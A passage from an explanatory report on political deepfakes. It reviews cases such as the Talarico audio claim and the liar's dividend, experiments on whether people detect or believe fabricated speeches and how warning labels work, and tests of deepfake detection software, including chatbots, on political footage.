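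Lead Stories' *What We Know About A Claim That A Recording Proves Texas Senate* (2026) gives a transcript and the denials. The centre said it had never treated Talarico, and he said he had never been to Ohio. Sortor posted that the discharge came "earlier this week", which fits "this evening" only if the call was already some days old. Vespa's *The Full Audio of the Talarico-Ohio Mental Health Center Call* (2026), also for Townhall, reported that a fuller version contained conflicting timelines.

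It is still unclear how the recording came about. In *Was the Talarico Audio AI?*, Saul (2026) raised the possibility that the voice was synthetic. Someone could also have posed as the employee, or a real employee could have misread a screen or gone along with a confident caller. If a real employee made a mistake, the recording is authentic but the claim is still false. A detector can't reveal such a mistake, because it can only assess how the sound was produced. The centre's statement is far better evidence about whether Talarico was a patient.

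After the denial, Talarico's campaign let a New York Times reporter review time-stamped images from his home security camera, according to Rumpf's *Talarico Campaign Provides Time-Stamped Security Cam Images to NYT* (2026). Because the campaign supplied the images, a determined sceptic could doubt them too. IBTimes UK's *MAGA X Accounts Accused of 'Manufacturing' James Talarico's Hospital Scandal* (2026) describes an analysis that identified 605 copied or near-identical posts on X spreading the claim. It found no independent proof that anyone had coordinated them.

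*How Ken Paxton's allies ignited an anti-Talarico conspiracy* (Klibanoff, 2026) compares the episode to an old story about Lyndon Johnson, who supposedly wanted to spread an obscene rumour about an opponent just to make him deny it. On that view, demanding proof harms the target whether or not the target provides it.

### War footage in Ukraine

The same disbelief affects footage of ordinary people in wars, not just famous people with large staffs. Twomey, Ching and colleagues documented this early. For *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (2023), they collected 4,869 tweets about deepfakes and the Russian invasion of Ukraine from the first seven months of 2022 and grouped their content into themes.

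Many of the tweets were sensibly cautious and gave advice on checking sources. But the researchers also found numerous videos that people had wrongly called deepfakes. As they explain in The Conversation, some of these were misleading in simpler ways, with false subtitles or footage from other wars. Others were real recordings of events in Ukraine. Some users had stopped trusting any video from the war, and some believed that world leaders were dead and had been replaced by deepfakes. The 2026 story about Netanyahu was a new version of this theory.

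The study shows that these reactions exist but not how common they are, because the researchers selected tweets that were about deepfakes. People who accepted a real video as genuine had no reason to mention deepfakes.

Twomey and colleagues also warn that efforts to raise awareness of deepfakes, including deepfakes the Ukrainian government made to educate the public, may undermine trust in legitimate videos. The same concern applies to prebunking, including the Ukrainian warning before the fake Zelensky surrender. Anyone who took that warning literally had a reason to doubt Zelensky's real addresses too. The concern is reasonable, but tweets are weak evidence for it because the researchers did not compare people who had received a warning with similar people who hadn't, and someone who already distrusted a video could have learned the word "deepfake" elsewhere.

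The extra suspicion creates more work for people who have real footage. Gregory told Chowdhury that human rights groups now have footage of conflicts authenticated in advance, because they expect someone to call any damaging evidence AI-generated. Authentication takes time and expertise, both of which a witness with a phone usually lacks.

### When the person shown makes the claim

Politicians were calling evidence fake well before generative AI, which makes the excuse easier to believe. In 2017 Jim Fouts, an American mayor, said that tapes of him making derogatory remarks about women and Black people were "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them.

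In early September 2025, a clip spread of someone throwing a bag from an upper window of the White House. Staff told reporters that it showed a contractor doing routine maintenance. When a reporter asked Trump about it, he said that the video was probably AI-generated and that the windows didn't open. He may not have known what his staff had said, and he had little to gain from calling the clip fake, since it didn't show him or implicate him in anything. But he then said that if something really bad happened, he might have to just blame AI, which is an unusually open description of the liar's dividend for a politician.

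In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether the tactic works through five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive remark. The researchers randomly varied how the politician appeared to respond. In four of the experiments, he either stayed silent or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation.

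The false claim came in two versions, one appealing to uncertainty (nobody can tell what is true any more) and the other blaming the politician's opponents. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to him.

Two of the experiments also varied whether participants watched a clip of about ten seconds or read a transcript of the same words. The table gives the gain in support compared with silence, in standard deviations. A gain of 0.2 would move a person from the middle of the sample to about the 58th percentile.

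| False claim | Text, Feb 2021 | Text, Nov 2022 | Video, Feb 2021 | Video, Nov 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Blames opponents | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear gain | 0.14 |

With text, a single false claim wins a politician useful support. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read about a silent politician said they would not support him, compared with 32 to 34% of those who read a false claim. The claims also worked on supporters of the other party. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among people from the politician's own party and by 0.17 among people from the opposing party.

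It is less clear that the claims worked by changing what people believed. Earlier experiments found no reliable change in belief, but the last one asked more clearly whether the politician "really said" the words, and the share who believed so fell from 44% to about 36%. Some people may have believed the scandal and still liked a politician who fought back.

A separate experiment compared the appeal to uncertainty, which mentions misinformation, with an apology and with a plain denial. The appeal gained 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. It also did slightly better than the plain denial, but that difference could easily be chance. So mentioning misinformation may not add much to a plain denial, which politicians could always make.

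Schiff and colleagues also found some evidence that a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim removed the benefit. However, the benefit in that experiment was small to begin with, at 0.08 standard deviations. The fact-check also appeared immediately and everyone saw it, which rarely happens outside a survey.

### Would video still resist a false denial in 2026?

The study's finding about video was the reassuring one, but it is also the most likely to be out of date. In February 2021, 22% of participants had never heard of deepfakes. By November 2022, that had fallen to 8%, and blaming opponents had begun to work against video evidence. The November 2022 experiment took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and recruited participants through a different survey company, so growing awareness is only one possible explanation. Both experiments came before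 convincing video generators were widely available.

Expert findings now make it easier to claim that a real video is fake. WFAE's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reports that deepfakes have become good enough to evade tools that Farid built. A spokesman who called a clear video a deepfake in 2021 was claiming something that most people had never seen done well, but by 2026 many of them had made such videos on their phones.

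The reaction to Netanyahu's videos supports the same conclusion, but only indirectly. Many people rejected clear footage even though he said it was real. Those people already wanted to believe that he was dead, and a politician caught on video mainly needs to keep supporters who want to believe that he is innocent. Both groups have a motive to accept a weak excuse, so we cannot learn much from either about voters with no strong feelings. The experiments are a better guide to those voters.

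The excuse could also become less effective as it becomes familiar. People who have heard several politicians blame AI for real recordings may start to treat the claim as a sign of guilt. The experiments can't rule this out, because each participant encountered the claim only once or twice, from a politician who had left office.

The advantage of video over text has probably shrunk since 2022 but is unlikely to have vanished. A video usually gives investigators more to check than a quotation does, including the room, the other people present and sometimes footage from a second camera. A sound recording gives them less to check than a video, and voice clones are cheaper and easier to make than convincing video. A politician recorded by a hidden microphone is therefore probably in the best position to blame AI and be believed, though the experiments did not test sound on its own.

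## Do people believe fabricated speeches, and do they change their views?

A voter in Velmark who watches the fake video of President Korvin ordering the army to withdraw may fail to recognise that it is fake, may believe that Korvin gave the order, and may think less of her afterwards. These outcomes don't always go together. A voter who thinks the footage is real may still doubt the order because it contradicts everything Korvin said the day before, and one who knows the video is fake may still think less of her.

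In experiments, people asked to look for faked political speeches caught most of those made with the tools of 2023, but few people became suspicious unprompted. A large minority believed deepfakes of an invented scandal, though perhaps no more than believed a written account of it. A single clip can lower opinions of a politician, usually modestly, and labeling it as fake removes only part of that effect. None of these experiments measured actual votes.

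### Recognising a fake

Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants for *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*. They mainly used 32 speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them real. They made the fakes with software that matched the speaker's lips to a new soundtrack. Voice actors recorded the first soundtracks, and the researchers later used 2023 software to add versions with cloned voices and better visuals.

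Participants encountered the speeches in different formats. The first two columns of the table show how often they were right when asked whether a speech was fabricated; guessing would score 50%. The last two columns come from an experiment in which researchers asked 200 people what came to mind after each speech, without mentioning fakes. Coders then counted the answers that expressed suspicion.

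| Format | Correct, actors' voices | Correct, voice clones | Fakes suspected unprompted | Real speeches suspected unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Sound only | 81% | 65% | 13.0% | 8.6% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% | 32.4% | 6% |

Participants recognised fakes best on video, the format many people assume is the most deceptive. Viewers of a video can judge the voice, the face and any mismatch between them, as well as the words they would get from a transcript.

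Voice clones made fabricated speeches harder to detect. In an experiment that used the same improved pictures throughout, participants caught 83% of the fakes with an actor's voice and 72% of those with a cloned voice. They correctly identified 86% of the real speeches.

People did much worse when they weren't prompted to consider authenticity, which is closer to ordinary life. Viewers made no comment about authenticity on about two thirds of the fake videos, though some may have had doubts that they didn't write down. With sound alone, people suspected the fakes only slightly more often than the real recordings. This is a concern for cases like the New Hampshire robocall and the Slovak recording, where listeners heard only a voice.

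Convincing video seems to make a fake voice harder to detect. In another of the experiments, Groh and colleagues took real footage of the two presidents and replaced the sound with an actor reading the same words. Participants identified the voice as an impostor's about 85% of the time when they heard only the audio, but about 75% of the time when they also saw the footage.

Seeing more fakes also did not make people more suspicious. Groh and colleagues showed some participants a set in which 20% of the speeches were fabricated and others a set in which 80% were, without telling them the share. The 80% group called both real and fabricated speeches fake slightly less often than the 20% group did.

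People seem to judge clips by what they expect of the speaker, as well as by technical flaws. Among the real clips, participants most often misjudged a conversation between Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev, picked up by a live microphone. Among the fakes, they most often missed a cloned Trump talking about his respect for women.

Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants in *As good as chance* and found that people detect deepfakes about as well as chance. Groh's figures are higher partly because the clips showed Biden and Trump, whom most Americans have heard speak for many hours, whereas many recognition studies use strangers. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 40 studies and list familiarity with the person as one influence on accuracy. They also found that researchers measured performance in such different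 ways that the results were hard to compare.

Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, found that people's accuracy reached only 62.2% even in experiments designed to improve it through training. All of these averages describe older fakes, so they are better treated as a record of past accuracy than as estimates for 2026.

### Combining sight, sound and knowledge

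More recently, Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, studied how people decide whether a clip is real. They recruited 195 adults aged 21 to 40 and showed each one four short clips of public figures, two real and two fake, from a set of 20 they had collected from YouTube and similar sources. Participants correctly identified 79% of the real clips and 72% of the fakes. Their confidence was the same for both, at just under 3.6 out of 5, so it did not indicate whether they had been fooled.

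After each clip, participants ticked the clues they had used, which fell into three groups: what they saw, what they heard and what they already knew. They used all three in about 80% of judgements on fakes, but this didn't help. They were right 71% of the time with all three and 82% with only one, a difference that could easily be chance because few people relied on only one. With real clips, they were right more often with all three (82%) than with only one (62%), though this difference was also borderline.

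Chen and Goh suggest that in a real video the face, the voice and the content fit together, so viewers who check one against another are reassured. In a good fake, these clues may conflict too faintly for viewers to interpret. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

The paper also reports how accurate people were when they used each clue, such as facial appearance or tone of voice. These figures look like a mistake, because each of the 18 equals the share of judgements in which participants ticked that clue. For example, participants ticked facial appearance for 327 of the 390 fakes, which is 84%, and the accuracy given for that clue is also 84%. The figures seem to show how often people used each clue, so readers can't use them to judge which clues to trust.

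### Believing what the fake says

In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick published one of the first experiments on whether a political deepfake deceives people. They used a BuzzFeed video in which Obama seems to insult Trump crudely, before a split screen reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele is the voice. They divided a representative sample of 2,005 people in Britain into three groups. One group saw a four-second clip of the insult, another saw a 26-second clip that ended with it, and the third saw the whole video, including the reveal.

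The researchers then asked whether Obama had ever used that word for Trump. About 15% of those who saw the short clip said yes, as did 16% of those who saw the longer one and 17% of those who saw the full video, which included the reveal. With groups this large, hiding the reveal could have raised the share deceived by little more than two percentage points. But it did increase uncertainty, as about 36% of those who saw a clip without the reveal answered "I don't know", compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full video.

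Vaccari and Chadwick concluded that deepfakes are more likely to confuse people than to mislead them, which fits the results for this video. But the insult was very out of character for Obama, and a more believable lie might have deceived more people. Some participants may also have reasoned that nobody knows what Obama says in private. Because every participant saw some version of the video, the experiment can't show how many would have said yes without seeing any of it.

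Their other conclusion, that this uncertainty reduces trust in news on social media, has less support. They could randomise which clip people saw but not how uncertain people felt, so those who felt uncertain may have differed from the rest in other ways. The estimated effect was also tiny. By creating uncertainty, the deceptive clips lowered trust by 0.015 on a four-step scale.

Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, compared deepfakes with fake text and audio, the comparison that matters most for deciding whether deepfakes are a new kind of threat. They worked with a professional actor and industry partners to make new deepfakes of political scandals, and presented the same falsehoods to other participants as text or audio. According to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, from Lucas's university,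 WashU, more than 40% of a representative American sample believed the invented scandals on video, but text headlines and audio recordings were about as convincing. The 40% therefore mostly reflects how readily people believe a scandal, and is little guide to what video adds.

Better fakes might have been more convincing. Groh and colleagues later tested videos from this research, and participants identified the two deepfakes of Trump as fake 97% of the time. The researchers suggest that viewers may have noticed distortions or comic timing in some of the clips. A video with noticeable flaws can be no more credible than a headline, even if a flawless video would be more credible.

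The quality of the fake mattered in an experiment on false memories. According to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, 6% of participants falsely remembered an invented event after reading about it. The share was 14% with a homemade audio or video deepfake, and 25% with a better fake made using a paid service. The influence on political attitudes was modest for one of the two stories and absent for the other.

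### Changing an opinion of the politician

Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2020), in *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, made a deepfake of a leading politician of the CDA, the Dutch Christian Democrats. In five seconds of altered video, he seems to joke about the crucifixion. A comparison group saw the original five seconds. The 278 participants rated him on a seven-point scale, and those who saw the deepfake gave him 4.31 on average, compared with 4.62 in the other group. The difference is 0.30 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 38th percentile.

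The fake was poor, and the researchers admit that the mouth sometimes moves like that of a ventriloquist's dummy. When the 84 viewers who found the clip less than credible were asked why, only 12 mentioned that someone might have manipulated it. Many of the others said they didn't find any politician credible.

The politician's party also scored slightly lower among those who saw the fake, at 4.46 against 4.76 on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers rightly treat this as a null result. But with a sample this small, the true drop could have been as large as 0.85 points, so the experiment doesn't rule out harm to the party.

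Dobber and colleagues also tested whether a fake does more damage when aimed at the people most likely to take offence, so they recruited extra Christians. Christians as a group did not react more strongly. Ratings fell more clearly among people with no religion, averaging 4.15 with the fake and 4.62 without it.

After their broader prediction had failed, the researchers singled out very religious Christians who had voted for the CDA. In that group the fake did seem to hurt both the politician and the party, while CDA voters as a whole barely reacted, perhaps out of loyalty. The evidence that targeted deepfakes work therefore comes from just 24 people, 14 of whom had seen the fake. The result for the politician is also statistically significant only under a test that considers a drop and ignores the possibility of a rise.

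Deepfakes with more extreme messages have since done clearer damage to the politicians they target. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, published in March 2026, reports experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which participants answered questions in three waves. According to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, participants watched either a genuine address or a fake. The American fake made Nancy Pelosi appear to sympathise with the rioters who broke into the Capitol. The Dutch one made Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appear to give an extremist speech against immigrants.

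The fake videos harmed both politicians' reputations, even among viewers who realised they were fake. However, they were compared with a genuine, milder speech, so the effect of the video can't be separated from the effect of the message. People who only read that Pelosi had praised the rioters might also have thought less of her.

Researchers still disagree on whether video does more harm than text. Contrary to what Barari and colleagues found, an experiment with 2,085 participants found that fake videos of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal badly damaged an innocent politician's reputation and changed voting intentions, while text-only fakes did not. But cheapfakes did as much harm as deepfakes in that experiment, so neither result suggests that AI itself makes a lie more persuasive.

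A fake can also change beliefs about subjects other than the speaker, sometimes for the better. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned* describes an experiment in which 1,346 people each watched one of four videos of Trump. Some were deepfakes in which he took back false statements about wind energy. The humorous versions could reduce belief in those statements.

### What happens when the clip carries a label

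In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments to test whether telling viewers that a clip is fake reduces its influence. For the first two, they made a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, appears to admit to a bribe on a hidden camera. They made the fake by swapping one actor's face for another's. In a control version, slot machine noise covered the incriminating words.

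In the first experiment, with 175 Americans, some participants saw the fake confession after a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". They rated Carter's guilt at 0.87 on a scale from −3 to 3, where zero meant it was impossible to say. Those who saw the control version rated it at −0.40. The difference was 0.96 standard deviations, a large effect.

The second experiment, with 275 people, added groups who saw the fake without a warning or saw a real recording of the same scene. The control group rated Carter's guilt at −0.29.

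| Video | No warning | Warning that this video is fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fake confession | 2.14 | 0.62 |
| Real confession | 2.18 | 1.29 |

The warning removed about 60% of the fake's influence, measured from the control group's rating, but warned viewers still differed from the control group by 0.60 standard deviations. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely attached the warning to the real confession, it reduced that confession's influence too. This effect would help a politician who wants to dismiss real evidence as fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend.

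The third experiment, in September 2024, involved 223 people in Britain and a video, made with generative AI, of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Without a warning, viewers relied on the fake at least as readily as on a real recording of the actor. Of those who saw the fake, 88% concluded from the video that she was guilty, compared with 83% of those who saw the real recording. With a warning, the share for the fake fell to 56%.

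Giving a labelled clip some weight can be rational. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that an official takes bribes, that a real confession would settle the matter, and that the label has an 80% chance of being right. The viewer should then put the chance of guilt at 28% (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28). But distrust of the label doesn't fully explain why viewers give such clips weight. In the first experiment, 28 of the 52 warned participants who said they thought the video was a deepfake still cited its content as a reason to think Carter guilty.

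Two features of the design may have exaggerated the effect. Carter and the scandal were fictional, and some participants may have answered as they would about a film character. Clark and Lewandowsky say they can't exclude this, though no participant's written answers suggested it. The first two experiments also excluded people who couldn't say where Carter claimed to have hidden the money. That check would have removed viewers who stopped paying attention after hearing that the video was fake, the people on whom the label had worked best.

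*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) avoided the second problem by keeping every participant in the analysis. It reports two experiments in Britain, each with 1,250 people. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run crash, and most then watched an AI-generated witness name a local politician as the driver. The videos of James Talarico's supposed former pupil were the same type of fake.

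A warning again reduced the video's influence without eliminating it. The second experiment introduced the witness to some participants as a respected doctor and to others as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Even among participants who were told of the convictions and given a deepfake warning, the video raised the politician's perceived guilt by roughly one standard deviation. But the comparison group had seen no video and read nothing that accused him, so this measures the effect of making an accusation at all. A written accusation might have had much of the same effect.

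Introducing the speaker as a respected doctor or a fraudster changed people's judgements by about 0.7 standard deviations, and warning them that no real person was speaking changed them by about 0.5. The speaker's apparent identity can therefore matter more than such a warning. The warning did reduce the doctor's influence more than the fraudster's, which is mildly encouraging for countering fakes of trusted figures.

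Unexpectedly, British participants in the first experiment found the fake witness more believable with an Indian accent than with a British one, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Spearing and colleagues suggest that listeners notice flaws more easily in a familiar accent. If so, a leader's own citizens may be harder to fool than people abroad, including foreign officials.

These warnings were also more prominent than most labels on social media, such as the small one on the French coup video. In Spearing's experiments, the warning appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds before the video began. Labels may do less to stop people from spreading a clip than to stop them from believing it. Clark and Lewandowsky cite a 2025 study by Wittenberg and colleagues in which AI labels reduced belief in online content but hardly changed how likely people said they were to engage with it.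 More concrete wording may help, as it reduced engagement with deepfakes among 317 social media users in China.

### What survey experiments leave out

Survey participants typically watch a clip once, answer questions and then learn that it was fake. Outside a survey, the same clip may reappear in different feeds for days without correction. Psychologists know that repetition makes false statements seem truer, even to people who know better. A small effect could grow with each viewing, but it could also fade within days or shrink when people see rebuttals and competing news. Follow-up surveys can measure how long an effect lasts, but researchers can't ethically leave participants deceived.

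Survey participants also receive the clip from a researcher they have never met, while a voter may get it from a brother, a pastor or a hijacked television channel. The witness's introduction had a large effect in Spearing's experiment, which suggests that the sender matters, although the introduction described the person in the video, not the sender.

Panic is even harder to reproduce in an experiment. Participants paid about a pound for an eight-minute questionnaire have no reason to be afraid. Residents of Belgorod who heard the fake Putin address had to decide whether to leave home. They might have acted on a message they only half believed, because ignoring it would have been so dangerous if it were real. We can learn little about such decisions from experiments that ask about guilt or approval.

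The fakes used in experiments also become outdated. In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, more than half of the warned viewers who thought the video was fake pointed to something in the video, such as a visual defect. As those defects disappear, people will probably get worse at recognizing fakes. Fakes have less room to become more persuasive, because even a perfect one should be no more persuasive than a genuine recording of the same words. The fake confessions were already that persuasive when viewers weren't warned.

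The existing results rule out some of the more dramatic claims about the effect of a single viewing. In the Dutch experiment, the politician's rating plausibly fell by between 0.07 and 0.55 points on the seven-point scale, so a clip like that one doesn't turn the average viewer against a politician they previously liked. A crueller or more believable fake might do more, as the experiments with Pelosi and Buma suggest.

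The experiments can't rule out small effects that a survey would miss but that could decide a close election. Suppose a fake of Korvin lowers her support among those who see it from 50% to 49%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, researchers would need about 78,000 participants, with half shown the fake, compared with the 278 that Dobber and colleagues had.

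## Can software tell a fabricated speech from a real one?

Software can often tell fabricated speeches from real ones better than guessing, but no detector researchers have tested on political footage is reliable enough to settle a dispute alone. Accuracy depends on which program made the fake, how heavily a platform compressed the file and what threshold the user set for flagging a fake.

A detector can also miss a fake that people find obvious. In 2019 and 2020, 2,116 teams competed for a million dollars in the Deepfake Detection Challenge. The winning software was right about 65% of the time on new videos, half of which were fake. *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (Boháček and Farid, 2022) reports that the same software correctly classified 1.7% of the footage in the fake video of Zelensky surrendering, which Ukrainians had ridiculed the day it appeared.

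### What detectors read

Most detectors are neural networks. Developers train them on thousands of clips labelled real or fake, adjusting each network until its scores separate the two. The network may pick up faint patterns that a generator leaves in the pixels, or odd textures where a new face meets the original neck. People can't see most of these traces, and compressing or resizing the file can erase them. The network also learns only the faults in its examples, so it may miss fakes from a newer generator.

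Other detectors check for a single known fault. *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (Agarwal, Farid and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in early face swaps rarely blinked, because developers had trained the software on photographs that seldom showed closed eyes. Shortly after researchers published a detector based on blinking, the next generation of face swaps showed people blinking.

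Some detectors compare successive frames, since a generated face can flicker or change shape slightly as it moves. Others check whether the lips match the sound. A speaker has to close the lips to say "m", "b" or "p", so an open mouth at that moment is suspicious. But developers of lip-sync software train it to get this match right. Voice detectors cut the sound into short slices and measure how much energy falls in each band of frequencies. These measurements depend on the speaker's throat and mouth and on any software that produced the speech.

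A detector gives each clip a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a clip counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but flags more real clips. A platform that scans millions of uploads needs a low false-alarm rate, because its staff can check only a few of the flagged clips. A newsroom with one suspicious video can tolerate more false alarms. A detector's AUC measures only how well its scores rank fake clips above real ones, so it doesn't reflect the choice of threshold.

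### Models of one leader

Software can also learn how one person moves and flag any clip that doesn't match those movements. Barack Obama, for example, tends to tilt his head up when he smiles and down when he frowns. A face swap shows the performer's head movements instead, while a lip-synced video keeps Obama's own but changes his mouth so that it no longer moves in step with them.

Agarwal and colleagues built such models for five American politicians. Their software takes 20 measurements in each frame: the strength of 16 facial muscle movements, the nod and sideways tilt of the head, and the width and height of the mouth. For each ten-second clip, it calculates how closely each pair of measurements rises and falls together, which gives 190 numbers. A second program is trained on real clips to recognize the usual range of these numbers, and it flags anything outside that range as suspect.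 It doesn't need examples of fakes, which helps because new kinds keep appearing.

*Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* drew on about two usable hours of footage of Elizabeth Warren and twelve and a half of Obama. In the draft submitted for review, the Obama model had an AUC of 0.95 on face swaps but 0.83 on lip-synced clips, which keep most of his real movements. The table shows the model's errors on lip-synced fakes at three thresholds. The software gave each longer segment the median score of its ten-second clips.

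| Fakes accepted as real | Real ten-second clips rejected | Real longer segments rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 30% |
| 5% | 51% | 24% |
| 10% | 40% | 12% |

Using only the 29 most informative pairs of measurements raised the AUC on lip-synced clips to 0.95. But the researchers chose those pairs using some of their fakes, so the model might do worse on unfamiliar kinds of fake.

Heavier compression barely affected the model's performance, but a change of setting reduced it. The researchers had trained the model on Obama's weekly addresses, which he delivered to the camera. On other videos in which he faced the camera, the average AUC was 0.91. On interviews in which he looked at the interviewer, or paused and looked down, the AUC fell to 0.61. Adding interviews to the training footage raised it to only 0.82.

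Boháček and Farid (2022), in *Protecting world leaders against deep fakes using facial, gestural, and vocal mannerisms*, built a model of Zelensky that measures his arms and voice as well as his face. They used almost eight and a half hours of footage from four settings, including press briefings and his wartime bunker, and say that a model needs at least eight hours. Their 40 measurements make 780 pairs, and the most distinctive pair reflected his habit of gesturing with his left arm while his right arm hangs at his side.

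Combining measurements of the face, arms and voice worked much better than using any one of them. With the threshold set to accept 95% of real clips, the face alone caught 19% of the lip-synced fakes and the voice alone caught 70%. All three together caught every fake, even at a threshold that accepted 99.9% of real clips.

There are good reasons to doubt that perfect score. The researchers had only about three minutes of Zelensky deepfakes, made up of the surrender video and two minutes they had commissioned. The other "impostor" footage, none of which showed Zelensky, consisted of 57 minutes of interviews with public figures such as Joe Biden and Angela Merkel, and 63 minutes of face-swapped videos from an older collection. The clips of the real Zelensky also overlapped heavily, with a new one starting about every sixth of a second. Because the researchers split these clips at random between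 training and testing, nearly every test clip was almost identical to one in the training set. The false-alarm rate on a new speech would probably be higher than in the test. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on separate segments.

Boháček and Farid also assumed that generators produce only a few frames at a time and so can't reproduce habits that show over ten seconds. That was reasonable in 2022, but current text-to-video models generate several seconds of video at once, including the hands. A forger would still need a model that had learned Zelensky's particular habits.

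Any model of this kind would be less reliable when the speaker is ill. If President Korvin recorded a genuine New Year greeting after her stroke, with a stiff arm and slurred speech, a model of her old habits would probably flag it as fake. Such a model might have flagged Ali Bongo's real address in Gabon for the same reason.

A newer approach avoids training a separate model for each leader. Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues (2026), in *MOTIF*, trained a network on real interviews with more than 5,000 people until it could tell whether two clips showed the same person. To check a suspect clip of a leader, the software fits a three-dimensional face to each frame and compares the clip with genuine videos of that leader. It then checks whether the mismatch is larger than the normal variation among the genuine videos.

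Its average AUC on four test sets was 0.91, compared with 0.95 for the best general detector. After compression similar to that of a video platform, its AUC fell to 0.86, while none of the general detectors exceeded about 0.70. Lip-synced fakes were again a problem, with an AUC of 0.64 on those in one test set, although it was 0.97 on another set made with the same lip-sync program.

Affatato and colleagues also found that measurements of face shape accounted for nearly all the accuracy, and that tracking them over time added only about a percentage point. This suggests the software mostly recognises a face rather than a manner of speaking. That would explain why it performs poorly when the face really is the leader's. However, the researchers suspect that their shape measurements also capture some movement.

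### Results on political footage

Lin and colleagues tested existing detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, using each tool as released. The best AUC among 15 academic and government detectors was 0.748 on images and 0.737 on video. Two of the three government tools, designed to recognise an older type of generated image, missed at least 97% of the fake videos.

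Commercial tools were much better on images, where four of the nine had AUCs above 0.94. Only three commercial tools could process video, and the best of them had an AUC of 0.78.

Ten AI chatbots also rated each item from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to be AI-generated. GPT-5 did best overall, with an AUC of 0.966 on images and 0.853 on video. The free chatbots mostly did little better than guessing.

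The table compares two commercial tools with three paid chatbots on video. Lin and colleagues report how many fakes each tool missed. The last column is calculated from those figures and the overall accuracy. Together they imply 141 fake and 32 real videos, though the study's text gives the number of real videos as 27.

| Tool | AUC on video | Fake videos missed | Real videos wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
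| Hive Moderation | 0.78 | 66% | 3 of 32 |
| AI or Not | 0.59 | 17% | 19 of 32 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 37% | 2 of 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 | 28% | 6 of 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 25% | 10 of 32 |

Hive missed most of the fakes but rarely flagged a real video. AI or Not caught most of the fakes but also flagged more than half of the real videos. The false-alarm rates are imprecise because there were few real videos. Three errors in 32 real videos are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 25%.

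Accuracy alone is a poor way to compare these tools. LLaVA-v1.5-13B, a free chatbot, labelled every video fake and was right 81.5% of the time because most of the videos were fake. None of the commercial tools matched that figure on video. The researchers also counted memes and simple edits as fakes, so a tool that correctly found no AI in a spliced clip could still be scored as wrong.

The chatbots saw only ten still frames from each video, so they couldn't use movement or sound. They may also have recognised famous fakes from news coverage in their training data or from a web search, which wouldn't help with a new video. The researchers ran these tests in 2025, and newer chatbots may do better. But a chatbot can also give a convincing reason for a wrong answer, as Grok, the chatbot on X, did with genuine videos of Netanyahu.

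Newer generators make the task harder. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real clips of people speaking in public and made 2,420 fakes with seven recent generators. Nine detectors had AUCs between 0.440 and 0.697 on these clips, compared with 0.756 to 0.943 on a set of face swaps and talking faces. All nine were trained on the same 2019 collection of manipulated faces, which included no scenes generated from scratch. *DF26* gives results by type of generator for two of the detectors, which had AUCs of 0.345 and 0.483 on fakes from commercial generators, both worse than guessing. People also did poorly, recognising 52.6% of the fakes.

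Cakiroglu and colleagues tested six published detectors on CivicBench, a set of 10,800 generated clips of invented politicians and 2,632 real political clips. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.448 to 0.781. Developers usually set a detector's threshold on general video. The researchers did the same, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the detectors wrongly flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of the real political clips.

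The rate also varied by source. The same detectors flagged 15.9% to 25.9% of clips from US State Department briefings, and another detector, designed to resist manipulation, flagged 91.5%. A foreign ministry should therefore test a detector on its own genuine footage and reset the threshold before using it.

Some of the poor results stemmed mostly from how the researchers sampled the videos. They used different frame rates for the real and generated clips, and the sampling rate alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.895. Two detectors that rely on changes between frames were affected by this difference and rated many real clips as more suspicious than the fakes. A similar mismatch could also make a bad detector look excellent.

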